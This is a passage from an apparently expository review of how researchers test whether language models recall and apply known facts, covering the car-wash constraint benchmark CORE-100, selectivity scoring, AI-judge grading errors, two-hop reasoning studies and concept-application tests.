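The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, chose driving in all six phrasings of the car-wash question and would have passed an ordinary test. But its curve also fell with distance. It only weakly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away (s = 0.9), so a modest shift was enough to change its answer to driving. The researchers conclude that it was making the same kind of decision as the others, from a different starting point. That inference is weaker than the one about the six failing models, because a model that fully grasped the constraint might still find walking 100 kilometres more absurd than walking 10 metres.

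### From 500 prompts to 100 matched pairs

To find out how common such errors are, the researchers wrote 500 prompts and collected ten answers to each from 14 models. The prompts include an option that seems appealing because it is near, quick, cheap or aptly named, but in most of them an unstated constraint rules that option out. Sometimes an object has to be at the destination, as the car does at the car wash. In other cases the means can't do the job, a precondition isn't met, the place doesn't offer the service, or a required step or time window prevents it.

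On the 142 basic prompts with a constraint, the models averaged 84.2% accuracy. They did worst when the constraint was that an object had to be present, at 61.5%, compared with 82% to 93% for the other kinds of constraint. On 19 scenarios written with three strengths of temptation, accuracy rose from 70.0% at the strongest to 76.1% at the middle level and 84.3% at the weakest.

The set also had 141 rewrites without the constraint, on which average accuracy fell to 73.9%. This suggests that some of the right answers came from a general preference for the cautious option, but the rewrites changed too many other details for the drop to be proof. One replaced a user who wanted a car washed before a road trip with a user picking up a gift card for a friend's birthday. The two versions of a scenario differed in length by ten words on average, and only four of the 100 pairs the researchers audited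 met the standard they later set.

They therefore built a new set, CORE-100, in which one small edit removes the constraint. In one pair, the edit replaces "couch" with "lamp", which is light enough to carry. The versions of a scenario differ in length by at most two words. Five people judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios without seeing another version of the same scenario in that round. At least four of the five had to agree on the best action, and two auditors had to agree that only the intended fact had changed.

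Forty-one of the candidate scenarios were rejected, some because they relied on a false or doubtful constraint. A model that ignores such a constraint has not failed to recall anything. One scenario assumed that jewellers don't replace watch batteries, but many do. Another assumed that household bleach can't chlorinate a pool, but it can. A third depended on a post office's rules for passport appointments, which are not common knowledge.

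### Selectivity

The researchers put the 100 pairs to ten models in July 2026, seven times per version, and had a simple program read off the choice. Let p_A be the probability that a model chooses the constrained action, such as driving to the car wash, when the constraint holds. Let p_R be the probability that it chooses the same action when the edit has removed the constraint. Selectivity is the difference:

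S = p_A − p_R.

S is 1 for a model that always responds correctly to the edit and 0 for a model that ignores the constraint, whether it guesses, always recommends walking or always recommends driving.

Most tests of this kind report only p_A, the accuracy on questions where the constraint holds. A model that always drives scores 100% on such a test. Averaging the accuracy on both versions gives a fairer score,

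B = [p_A + (1 − p_R)] / 2 = (1 + S) / 2.

Subtracting B from the one-sided accuracy gives

p_A − B = (p_A + p_R − 1) / 2 = [p_R − (1 − p_A)] / 2.

Here p_R is how often the model applies the constraint when it shouldn't, and 1 − p_A is how often it fails to apply it when it should. One-sided accuracy is therefore too high when the first error is more common than the second, by half the difference between the two error rates.

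Claude Opus 4.6 has p_A = 1.00 and p_R = 0.18. Its score on the one-sided test is perfect, but S is 0.82 and B is 0.91, so the test overstates its performance by 0.09. GPT-5.4 has p_A = 0.92 and p_R = 0.31, which gives S = 0.61, B = 0.81 and an overstatement of 0.11. This was the largest overstatement among the ten models, but one-sided accuracy was too high for all of them.

| | p_A | p_R | S | B |
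|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Paired scoring also changes the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 drops from first to fourth, and DeepSeek R1 rises from fifth to second. The human figures are somewhat inflated, because the same ratings were used to choose which scenarios to keep.

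Results for individual scenarios are more useful for diagnosis than averages. GPT-5.4 usually switched its answer correctly in 63 of the 100 pairs. In 29 pairs it usually chose the constrained action in both versions, so its right answers there don't show that it used the fact. It usually missed the constraint in the other eight, and a tester should look for recall failures in context in those pairs.

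The models missed most often in scenarios like the car wash, where an object has to be present. Across the ten models, p_A was 0.73 in those scenarios and at least 0.92 in each of the other groups. GPT-5.4 chose the constrained action 47% of the time when presence mattered and every time in the other groups. When the user wanted new tyres put on a car at a shop across the street, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors in the presence scenarios. The set has only 16 of these scenarios, so the figures for them are rough.

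### Stating the constraint and changing the prompt

Each scenario also came in a version that states the constraint in an added clause, such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry". Because adding any clause might change a model's answer, another version had an irrelevant clause of the same length in the same place, saying that the couch has a light grey cover. The three models that missed constraints most often gained the most when the constraint was stated. Compared with the version containing the irrelevant clause, accuracy rose by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B. The other seven models gained at most 7 points. Adding the irrelevant clause changed accuracy by no more than about 2 points.

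Stating the constraint eliminated most of the misses. Llama 4 Scout was right 80.6% of the time with the irrelevant clause and 96.7% with the constraint stated. It could usually apply the constraint when told it, which is evidence against application failure as the main cause of its misses.

If a model doesn't recall the constraints, asking it to list the necessary conditions before answering might help. The researchers tested this prompt on GPT-5.4, GPT-OSS-120B, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1, along with two others that asked the model to think step by step or to break the goal into steps or resources. Only one of these 12 combinations of prompt and model gave a reliable gain in selectivity, and it was small. Breaking down the goal raised S by 0.04 for DeepSeek R1. Listing conditions left GPT-5.4's p_A almost unchanged but raised its p_R by 0.05, making the model slightly less selective.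 A fourth prompt, which told the model to imagine that the most salient resource or place was unavailable, cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53, almost entirely through over-application.

These results don't rule out better prompts. The researchers tried one wording of each, and three of the four models already chose the constrained action at least 92% of the time when it applied, so they had little room to improve. GPT-OSS-120B, at 87%, had more room but did not benefit from listing conditions.

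On the earlier set of 500 prompts, the share that Llama 4 Scout got right in all ten tries rose from 51.2% to 57.8% when it was told to list conditions. The gain came from prompts without a constraint. On prompts with a constraint, which the instruction was meant to help with, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

One-sided scoring leaves other reported gains in doubt. Wu and colleagues told the model GLM-5.1 to check physical prerequisites first, and its rate of avoiding traps rose from 25.9% to 57.4%. Every item in their set contains an impossible premise, so the score doesn't measure whether the model also began rejecting sensible requests. The same doubt applies to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), which tests structured prompts only on the car-wash question.

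### A judge that marks right answers wrong

Researchers often have another model grade free-text answers, but the grader can make serious errors on paired questions if its instructions describe the constraint. CORE-100 tested this by having GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers whose choices a program had already extracted. When the instructions contained only the question, the correct answer and the model's response, GPT-5.4 agreed with the program every time. When they also described the constraint, as they might if the same instructions were used for both versions of a scenario, GPT-5.4 still graded every answer correctly where the constraint held, but it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong where the edit had removed the constraint.

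A judge like this makes models appear to over-apply a fact, and something similar may explain a conflict between two studies by some of the same researchers. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, report that prompts like those above do great harm. Asking GPT-5.4 to list conditions lowered its accuracy on scenarios without the constraint by 0.45, compared with 0.05 in *The Model Says Walk*. They relied on a single AI judge for all their grades, and one of the accuracies they report is −0.02, which is impossible. Differences in scenario texts and answer formats may also have contributed, but choices read by a program are safer evidence than an AI judge's grades.

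### Adding a statement check

*The Model Says Walk* assumes that models know the facts behind its constraints and never asks the models to state them directly. That assumption is reasonable for a leading model and a fact about car washes, but less safe for a model with four billion parameters or a fact about which shops offer which services. Without a statement check, a missed constraint could result from a missing fact or from either kind of recall failure.

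Li and colleagues looked for the knowledge in the internal states of two open-weight models. A simple classifier given those states could tell scenarios with a constraint from those without one 94.5% of the time for one model and 88.0% for the other. This shows that the models represent the two kinds of scenario differently, but not that they can state the fact.

Wu and colleagues came closer to a statement check. For four models, they took items where the model had noticed the impossible premise and gone ahead anyway. They removed the story and asked only whether a statement such as "a slotted spoon cannot hold liquid water" was right. The models answered 90% to 96% of these correctly. But this left out the items where the model never raised the problem, where it is most likely to lack the fact. The statement also contains the answer, so a model that tends to agree with what it reads would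 pass.

A better check for the car wash is to ask an open question in a new conversation, such as "What has to be at a car wash for it to do its job?" A follow-up in the same conversation, such as asking how the car will get washed if its owner walks, is unsuitable because it reveals the mistake. The question should also leave out the distance and the choice between walking and driving. The rest of the procedure can be the same as for the boiling point.

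The tester should run the check on every scenario, including those the model gets right. If a model passes the check for 100% of the scenarios it gets right but only 90% of those it gets wrong, missing knowledge may explain some of the errors, even though 90% looks high on its own. Combining the check with both versions of the scenario gives the following interpretations.

| Statement check | Constraint holds | Constraint removed | Likely reading |
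|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Right | Right | The model uses the fact |
| Pass | Wrong | Right | Recall failure in context, or application failure |
| Pass | Right | Wrong | Over-application or a cautious habit; the right answer is no evidence of recall |
| Fail | Wrong | Right | Missing fact, or recall failure on request |
| Fail | Right | Right | The check is too hard, or the question has another route to the answer |

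"Right" and "wrong" here have to mean right or wrong in most of several tries. Suppose a model answers each version eight times and chooses driving six times when the constraint holds and four times when it doesn't. A difference of two often arises by chance, so the model may not be responding to the constraint. The tester needs to collect more answers before putting such a scenario in any row of the table.

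## Testing chains of two or more known facts

Each car-wash scenario requires one fact, but other questions require two, and the model needs the first to identify the second. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) gives the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" To answer correctly, a model has to get from the song to John Lennon, whom the question doesn't name, and then from Lennon to his wife, Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question and the unnamed middle item, Lennon, the bridge.

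Two-hop questions are artificial, but a wrong answer to one has fewer possible explanations than a wrong answer about the car wash. The question states both relations, performer and spouse, so the model doesn't have to notice a hidden constraint or judge what the user wants. If it knows both facts, it only has to recall the first and use it to find the second.

### Running the test

The tester first runs a statement check on each fact, each in a new conversation: "Who performed *Imagine*?" and "Who was John Lennon's spouse?" If the model fails either check, the tester sets the item aside, because the tester could learn nothing about joining from a wrong answer to the joined question. If the model passes both, the tester asks the joined question in a third conversation and tells the model to reply with only a name. In a fourth, the tester asks it again but has the model write out its steps.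 The tester keeps thinking off in the first three conversations.

Each relation needs a single correct value. Lennon married twice, so a model that answers "Cynthia Powell" may have combined its facts correctly and still be marked wrong. *ImplicitHop* avoids this by using only 30 relations with a single value, such as a film's director or a person's year of birth. Strict pass marks matter more for chains than for single facts, because unreliable recall of any fact in the chain can make the answer wrong.

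When a model passes both checks but fails the joined question, it has the facts and can state them on request. Either it didn't recall Lennon, or it recalled him but didn't then recall Ono. Both are recall failures in context. If the model wrote no steps, a tester can tell them apart only by looking inside the network.

A longer chain can fail at more steps. *Omanic* (2026) tests each step twice, once giving the model the correct answers to all earlier steps and once giving it its own earlier answers, including any mistakes. If the model gets a step wrong only in the second test, it probably started from a wrong earlier answer. Even on questions where the models had answered every individual step correctly, their direct answers to the full question were right only about 60% of the time.

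### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Press and colleagues named this pattern of right parts and a wrong whole the compositionality gap. They found it in OpenAI's GPT-3 models, using questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use the measure, and they compute it in two ways. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, do both. Their definition counts failures as a share of all questions, while their main comparison of models counts them as a share of the questions whose parts the model got right:

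G_all = (parts right, whole wrong) / (all questions)

G_known = (parts right, whole wrong) / (parts right).

Choosing between G_all and G_known can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a small model knows both facts for 20 of 100 questions and fails to join them in 10 of those 20. A large model knows both facts for 90 of the same 100 questions and fails to join them in 27. G_all divides the failures by all 100 questions, giving 10% for the small model and 27% for the large one, which makes the large model look worse. G_known divides them by only the questions for which the model knows both facts, giving 50% for the small model and 30% for the large one, so the large model is better at joining the facts it knows.

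G_known is the right measure for diagnosis because it excludes questions that depend on facts the model doesn't know. But it therefore scores each model on different questions. The large model's 90 questions include obscure facts that the small model was not tested on combining, so a fair comparison of the two would use only questions whose component facts both models know.

Khandelwal and Pavlick tested a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on 18 kinds of two-step task. When the model got both steps right separately, it still failed to combine them on 20% to 100% of items, depending on the task. They also compared a wider range of models on four of the tasks. On those four, G_known fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39% for the largest (405 billion), but nearly all of that improvement came before 70 billion.

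Some of these failures may not come from difficulty joining facts. The prompts gave ten solved examples and a new item without instructions, so a model that saw *Heartbreak Hotel* paired with 1935 had to work out that the number was the singer's year of birth and not, say, the year of the song. The totals also include results from tasks that did not all require joining facts, since one of the four was pure arithmetic (add 100 and double the result).

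### Right answers without the bridge

A correct answer to the *Imagine* question is weak evidence that a model joined two facts. Texts about the song often mention Ono, so the model may have learned to go straight from the song to her, which researchers call a shortcut. A model can also score well by guessing. If most items in a test ask for the capital of the country that contains some American national park, the model can always answer Washington.

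In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) built a set of questions designed to prevent shortcuts. They dropped every question whose starting item and answer might have appeared together in training text. They also removed questions that a model could guess or solve from a partial match between names. One example is "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States.

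Success depended heavily on the kind of bridge. The best models joined the facts without written steps 80% of the time when the bridge was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year, as in the Johansson question. Testing only countries or only years would therefore give a misleading estimate of how well these models join facts. Yang and colleagues also found traces of the bridge in the models' internal states more often for the kinds of question that the models answered well.

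No filter of this kind is complete, because outsiders can't search the training text of commercial models. As a rougher check, *ImplicitHop* rejects a chain if the database Wikidata directly links two items that are not neighbours in the chain, or if one item's name contains another's. Some shortcuts will still get through, because many web pages mention items together that Wikidata does not link.

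### Facts invented for the test

Balesni and colleagues ruled out shortcuts by making up the facts. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of facts about fictional people. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 pairs, the training also included a question that combined the two facts ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered with and without written steps, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the training included only the separate facts.

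On those 243, the models recalled the single facts perfectly. With written steps, they also answered most of the joined questions, though GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Without written steps, all four performed at chance. In the two models that allowed the comparison, the correct cities were no more probable than random cities from other questions.

In slightly changed versions of the experiment, Llama 3 8B scored above chance without written steps if both facts had been in the same training document or if both were in the prompt. It also did better when only one of the facts was new. In that version, Balesni and colleagues taught it that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model knew more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it correctly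 answered about 20% of the questions that required both. If knowing one fact is independent of knowing the other, the model knew both facts for about 64% of the questions and combined them in nearly a third of those.

Testing with invented facts prevents a model from passing by shortcut, but facts taught in a short burst of extra training seem harder to combine than facts learned in ordinary training. So the total failure on Russ and Hay does not mean that the same model would fail on facts it learned from the web.

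### Recent models without written steps

Questions whose intermediate answer is a number make shortcuts unlikely even with real facts. One example is "Which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" Tesla died at 86 and element 86 is radon, but few texts would mention Tesla and radon together. On a set of questions like this, with enough possible answers that any single guess would be right less than 5% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro answers 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly without written steps. GPT-4, released in 2023, gets 10% and 4%. Every model in that comparison was at or near chance with four hops.

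For those Gemini scores, the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. The numbers aren't relevant to the question, but they give the model more room to compute before it answers. Without them, Gemini's scores drop to 46% and 18%. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns thinking off, so the test used prompts that discouraged it and marked any reply that came with thinking as wrong. There is a small chance that unreported thinking raised the scores.

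Claude Opus 4.5 can add two recalled numbers, such as an element's atomic number and somebody's age at death, with 86% accuracy if the prompt repeats the question five times. When asked which element has such a sum as its atomic number, it is right 7% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro falls from 89% to 36%. The two sets of questions differ slightly, but not enough to explain such a large drop. Opus 4.5 can recall two facts at once and add them, but it has trouble using a result it has not written down to look up another fact.

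OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can follow considerably longer chains. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) wrote 24 new puzzles and told Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to answer with their first token. OpenAI's interface reported no thinking in any of the 540 replies from each model. Four of the puzzles are versions of one chain. In the shortest, the model must work out which inventor Belgrade's airport honours, count the letters in his surname and give the element with that atomic number. The other three extend the chain backwards by replacing "Belgrade" with longer and longer descriptions.

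| How the puzzle identifies Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each version of the puzzle helps explain the errors on the next. Astra always found the solution when the puzzle named Belgrade, so its errors on the Danube version must come from failing to identify Belgrade or failing to use it in the next step. The drop from 70% to 62% is only four answers out of 50 and could be chance, but the drop to 20% is not. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. These are impressions from a small set of puzzles, and Subramani doesn't report asking for each fact separately, so the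 models may have failed some puzzles because they couldn't state a fact even when asked for it directly.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026), from the same month, includes a task called "n-hop lookup". The name suggests that the prompt contains the links, so the task would test whether a model can follow a chain without having to recall the facts in it. Without chain of thought (CoT), or written steps, Astra scored 100% on chains of up to ten links, and the earlier GPT-5.5 scored 63%. If the prompt did contain the links, Astra's trouble with Einstein and Belgrade comes more from recalling facts along the way than from keeping its place in the chain.

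Open-weight models were well behind Astra in October 2026. The three large ones tested in *ImplicitHop* joined two known facts from memory about half the time, but with four or more facts they were right at most 12% of the time. Two-hop questions alone would not have shown most of the gap with Astra.

### How training affects joining

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) looked to the training text to explain why a model can join some of the facts it knows but not others. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a birthday, an employer, four other attributes, a friend and an enemy. They then trained small models from scratch on these biographies. The models correctly answered about 97% of questions about single facts but almost none that joined two facts, such as when somebody's friend was born. Models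 with 124 million, 354 million and 774 million parameters all failed on these two-fact questions.

Next, Karmim and colleagues added text that joined facts about only one group of people. After further practice on questions about part of that group, the best version answered 76% of two-hop questions about the group's other members. For people outside the group, the score never exceeded 2% with any of the nine forms of added text. Within the group, sentences that named the bridge did not raise the score by themselves, while sentences that left it out raised the score to 54%, and to 71% when they were written as database entries instead of prose.

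Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can join facts without written steps only if its pretraining, the main phase of training on large amounts of text, included joined facts. The experiment supports this for small models and invented people. It is less clear that the successful models had learned to join facts, because the added text was about the same people as the test and the models may have memorised some of the joined facts directly. Their scores on three-hop questions stayed at 2% or below, which also suggests that they had not learned a general method. Karmim and colleagues themselves suspect that the models relied on associations tied to particular people.

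Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found that whether a model can join two facts depends on how it has used the second one, which leads from the bridge to the answer. They taught a small model many single symbolic facts and used only some of them in training questions that joined two facts. The model later answered new joined questions if their second fact had appeared in other joined questions, even if the first fact never had. If the second fact had only ever appeared alone, the model stayed near chance however long it was trained. Their analysis attributes this to the model's later layers, which had not learned to look up that fact from a bridge.

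This would explain several of the other results. When Balesni and colleagues invented both facts, Hay's birthplace had never appeared in training as the second step of a chain, and the models failed. When the second fact was the creator of Scala, it could already have appeared that way in web text, and the model sometimes succeeded. This may also be why models do better when the bridge is a country than when it is a year. Writers often mention the capital or language of the country where something is, but they less often go from a person's birth to other events of that year. That last explanation is a guess, since nobody has counted such passages in the training text of the models that Yang and colleagues tested.

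Large models may not need separate training to use each fact in a chain. Astra succeeded on the Belgrade puzzles, which Subramani made up, and it is unlikely that anyone had joined those particular facts before. But this doesn't refute the finding from small models, because each fact may have been the second step of some other chain in Astra's training text, which OpenAI does not publish.

Size and the amount of training also clearly affect whether a model can join facts, even when it does not have to recall them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens and gave them simple two-hop questions about years of birth, with the facts in the prompt. With no other text in the prompt, the 8-billion-parameter Transformers (the standard design) scored about 50%, while all the other models scored within five percentage points of the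 33% expected from guessing. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the Transformers' advantage. The much larger models in *ImplicitHop* had no such trouble with facts in the prompt. A tester should therefore not assume that a small model can join facts at all, even when it can state them.

### What written steps add

Letting the model write out its steps removes most of these failures. Claude Opus 4.5 knows 99.7% of the single facts behind the questions whose facts are linked by numbers. It answers 97% of the questions that combine these facts correctly with thinking on, but fewer than a third of the two-hop ones with thinking off. Since its parameters are the same in both cases, it fails with thinking off because it can't reliably combine the facts without writing out the steps, not because it doesn't know them.

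That conclusion depends on what we mean by joining. Once a model has written "The performer of *Imagine* is John Lennon", the bridge is in its context, and the rest of the question is no harder than "Who is John Lennon's spouse?" Success with written steps therefore shows that the model can divide the question into parts, answer them in order and use each answer in the next part, but not that it could have done the same internally. The experiment with Russ and Hay suggests that it sometimes can't, because 450 worked pairs were not enough to teach the models to answer without the steps.

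Written steps do not always help either. Khandelwal and Pavlick also compared reasoning models, which developers train to think before they answer, with ordinary models of the same generation. On their four tasks, G_known was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini, but DeepSeek's two models were closer, at 41% and 31%. The reasoning models had at most 2,000 tokens for thinking, and the prompts again lacked instructions, so part of the remaining gap may come from the test. The tester can read the steps to diagnose a single failure. If the model wrote the wrong performer, it failed to recall a fact that it had stated in the check. If it wrote "Lennon" and then named the wrong spouse, the second recall failed. If it wrote both facts correctly and still gave another name as its answer, that is an application failure.

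The comparison also has to use the same items with and without reasoning steps. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 two-fact questions without steps and 90 with them. If it passed the checks for both facts on only 60 of the 100, at least 30 of its 90 successes involve a fact it could not reliably state without thinking. Thinking may have helped it recall that fact as well as join it to the other. How much of the gain comes from joining can be measured only on the 60 items where the model knows both facts.

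A model that answers two-hop questions correctly by writing out the steps may still fail on other problems that need a known fact. In "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine*", the model can tell from the wording which two facts to look up. It can't do this when a user asks whether to walk to the car wash. The model can think at length about the distance and the weather without ever writing that the car has to be at the car wash, in which case the fact it needs never enters its context.

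## Testing whether definitions and rules are applied

Some questions depend on a definition or rule, such as what makes a poem a haiku or when a drug is unsafe, rather than on a particular fact like the name of John Lennon's spouse. A rule covers many cases, so a model that can state it perfectly may still get some wrong. The statement check has the model state the rule, and the applied question has it judge a case or produce one.

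Some applied questions name the rule, as in "Is this poem a haiku?" The name indicates which definition to recall, so a wrong answer is more likely to come from misapplying it. Other questions require the model to identify the relevant rule. For example, a medical note may list a drug and a kidney test without connecting the two.

### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested seven models of the GPT-4o generation on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as slant rhyme, 9 concepts from game theory, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. The test is based on the idea that people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. A correct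 definition is therefore good evidence that a student understands the concept, but it may be much weaker evidence for a model, which can go wrong in ways that people don't. When a model passes the questions that would prove understanding in a person and then misuses the concept, Mancoridis and colleagues call it potemkin understanding, after the sham villages.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers had it classify examples, write an example under set constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The reported failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both writing and editing.

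These numbers are not on one scale. A model that guesses blindly on a yes-or-no classification is wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate there:

failure rate for classifying = 2 × (wrong answers / all answers).

A rate of 1 means the model did no better than guessing, and 0.55 means it got about 28% of the examples wrong. Without the doubling, classifying was the task with the fewest errors overall.

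| Wrong answers after a correct definition | Classify | Write | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 28% | 40% | 40% |

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to write in that scheme, it failed to produce a rhyme, but when asked about the result, it recognised that the words did not rhyme. A missing definition can't explain this failure, because the model could state the rule and check a poem against it.

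Other failures in the study are harder to attribute to trouble with the concept, because the tasks also demanded other things. One game theory task was to build a three-by-three payoff table with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where nobody can gain without someone else losing) and sometimes with no repeated numbers. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every writing task in game theory. No model failed more than 27% of the time on the psychological biases, where it had to illustrate two biases and avoid a third. Each model wrote only one example per concept, so these rates rest on about ten answers each. Still, much of the trouble in game theory may have come from handling the numbers.

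Among the classification results, those for psychological biases are doubtful. The models got between 31% and 41% of these examples wrong, but the examples were Reddit posts, and the correct answer was the one that at least two of three psychologists had given about the writer. People can reasonably disagree about whether someone who distrusts a secretive girlfriend shows "naive cynicism". The psychologists also had the definition on the screen, whereas the classification question quoted in the paper only names the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no competent person would make, but they did not measure how people do on the same tasks.

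Testing whether a model can apply a rule also requires deciding how many cases it must get right. Mancoridis and colleagues tried a stricter entry test, which required some correct classifications as well as the definition, and report that it only modestly raised the chance that a model would get ten further cases right. But that standard is demanding, since a model that is right 72.5% of the time, the average in this study, would get ten in a row right about 4% of the time if its errors were independent.

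In each puzzle in *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), a model infers a rule from examples and applies it to ten new cases. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one case for 93% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23%. With one case per rule, a tester could easily have concluded that the model had the rule or that it didn't, depending on which case they chose.

### Whether a model agrees with its own examples

A model that misuses a concept may have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, such as that haikus have lines of five, eight and five syllables, or it may have no settled idea at all. To distinguish these, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own text and asked whether it was an example. Their score is twice the rate of disagreement, so 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means no better than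 chance. The average score was 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 0.03.

This test needs no answer key, but it can't detect a mistake that a model makes consistently. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.09, meaning its answers were nearly always consistent, yet it got about 27% of the classifications wrong. When two answers disagree, the test also doesn't show which one is wrong. In a related test, the researchers had models write new questions on a topic, answer them and grade the answers. One question asked how two people are related if the father of one and the mother of the other had grandfathers who were brothers. Claude correctly answered that they were third cousins, but did not accept that answer when grading it. This disagreement does count as a failure to apply the concept, but the failure was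 in the grading.

The LessWrong post *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* finds the incoherence measure interesting but objects to the premise about people, since students also memorise definitions and standard problems and pass exams without understanding much. That seems right, and it weakens the claim that only models fail this way. It doesn't affect diagnosis, which only requires scoring the definition and the cases separately.

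### A drug that the patient should not take

In medicine the rule is often unstated. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, gave six models short clinical texts, each paired with a statement, and asked whether the text entailed the statement, contradicted it or did neither. The models were OpenAI's o3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and the small Llama 3.2 3B. The test had ten items for each of four kinds of reasoning: whether a result shows cause and effect, whether a drug, dose and patient are compatible, whether the evidence supports a diagnosis, and how serious a risk is. Each item also had two true-or-false probes that tested the knowledge behind it. The models averaged 0.918 on the probes. On the main task they averaged 0.25 according to the paper's summary, but closer to 0.21 according to its tables. Jullien and colleagues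 conclude that the models have the clinical knowledge but lack the internal structure to reason with it.

One item shows why that conclusion goes too far. A 68-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. Her eGFR, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood, is 25. The model is given the statement that the treatment should improve her blood sugar, reduce her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys in the long term. It is meant to notice that an eGFR below 30 means severe impairment, recall that metformin then carries a much higher risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, conclude that she should not be expected to get these benefits, and answer "contradiction". On the ten items of this kind, the models averaged 0.04.

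The matching probe states that this dose is contraindicated because severe renal impairment, with an eGFR below 30, greatly increases the risk of lactic acidosis. The model only has to answer "true". Because the statement already includes the relevant kidney test, the threshold and the hazard, passing the probe shows that the model recognises the rule, which is weaker than recalling it. The second probe also names the hazard, but states that the dose is acceptable and adds no such risk. The instructions for the probes tell the model to use "established medical knowledge", while those for the main task ask only how the statement relates to the text, which a model could fairly take as an exercise in logic.

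Jullien and colleagues quote a reply that failed the main task. In it, the model wrote that metformin is commonly used to control blood sugar but is not known for protecting the kidneys, and answered "neutral". The quoted passage doesn't mention lactic acidosis. This is what a recall failure in context looks like, and high scores on the probes can't rule it out, because the probes don't test whether the model recalls the hazard unprompted. Another item describes a man with months of crusty nasal congestion, tiredness and muscle pain, which can point to a rare and dangerous inflammation of the blood vessels. According to the paper, the models failed at the first step because they never brought up the diagnosis.

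Some errors do fit the paper's conclusion. In one item, a woman has a fever, flank pain, painful urination and a urine culture positive for *E. coli*, but her doctor blames a pulled muscle. One model wrote that a urinary infection seemed reasonable given the objective evidence, then answered "contradiction" because the doctor had said otherwise. The model's working included both the evidence and what it implied, so this is an application failure.

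The labels are also a problem. Metformin may well lower this patient's blood sugar even though she should not take it, and the text does not logically exclude the other benefits. "Neutral" is therefore a defensible answer, because the paper defines a contradiction as a statement that can't be true if the text is true. Jullien and colleagues acknowledge that their strict labels may miss partly correct reasoning, such as a judgement that a treatment is plausible but unsafe. In another item, 40% of wounds treated with a cream healed within two weeks, with no comparison group, and the statement to judge is that the cream speeds healing. The correct label in the template for these items is "contradiction", yet in their discussion section Jullien and colleagues praise a reply of "neutral" as correct. If they scored replies by the template, they penalised sound answers.

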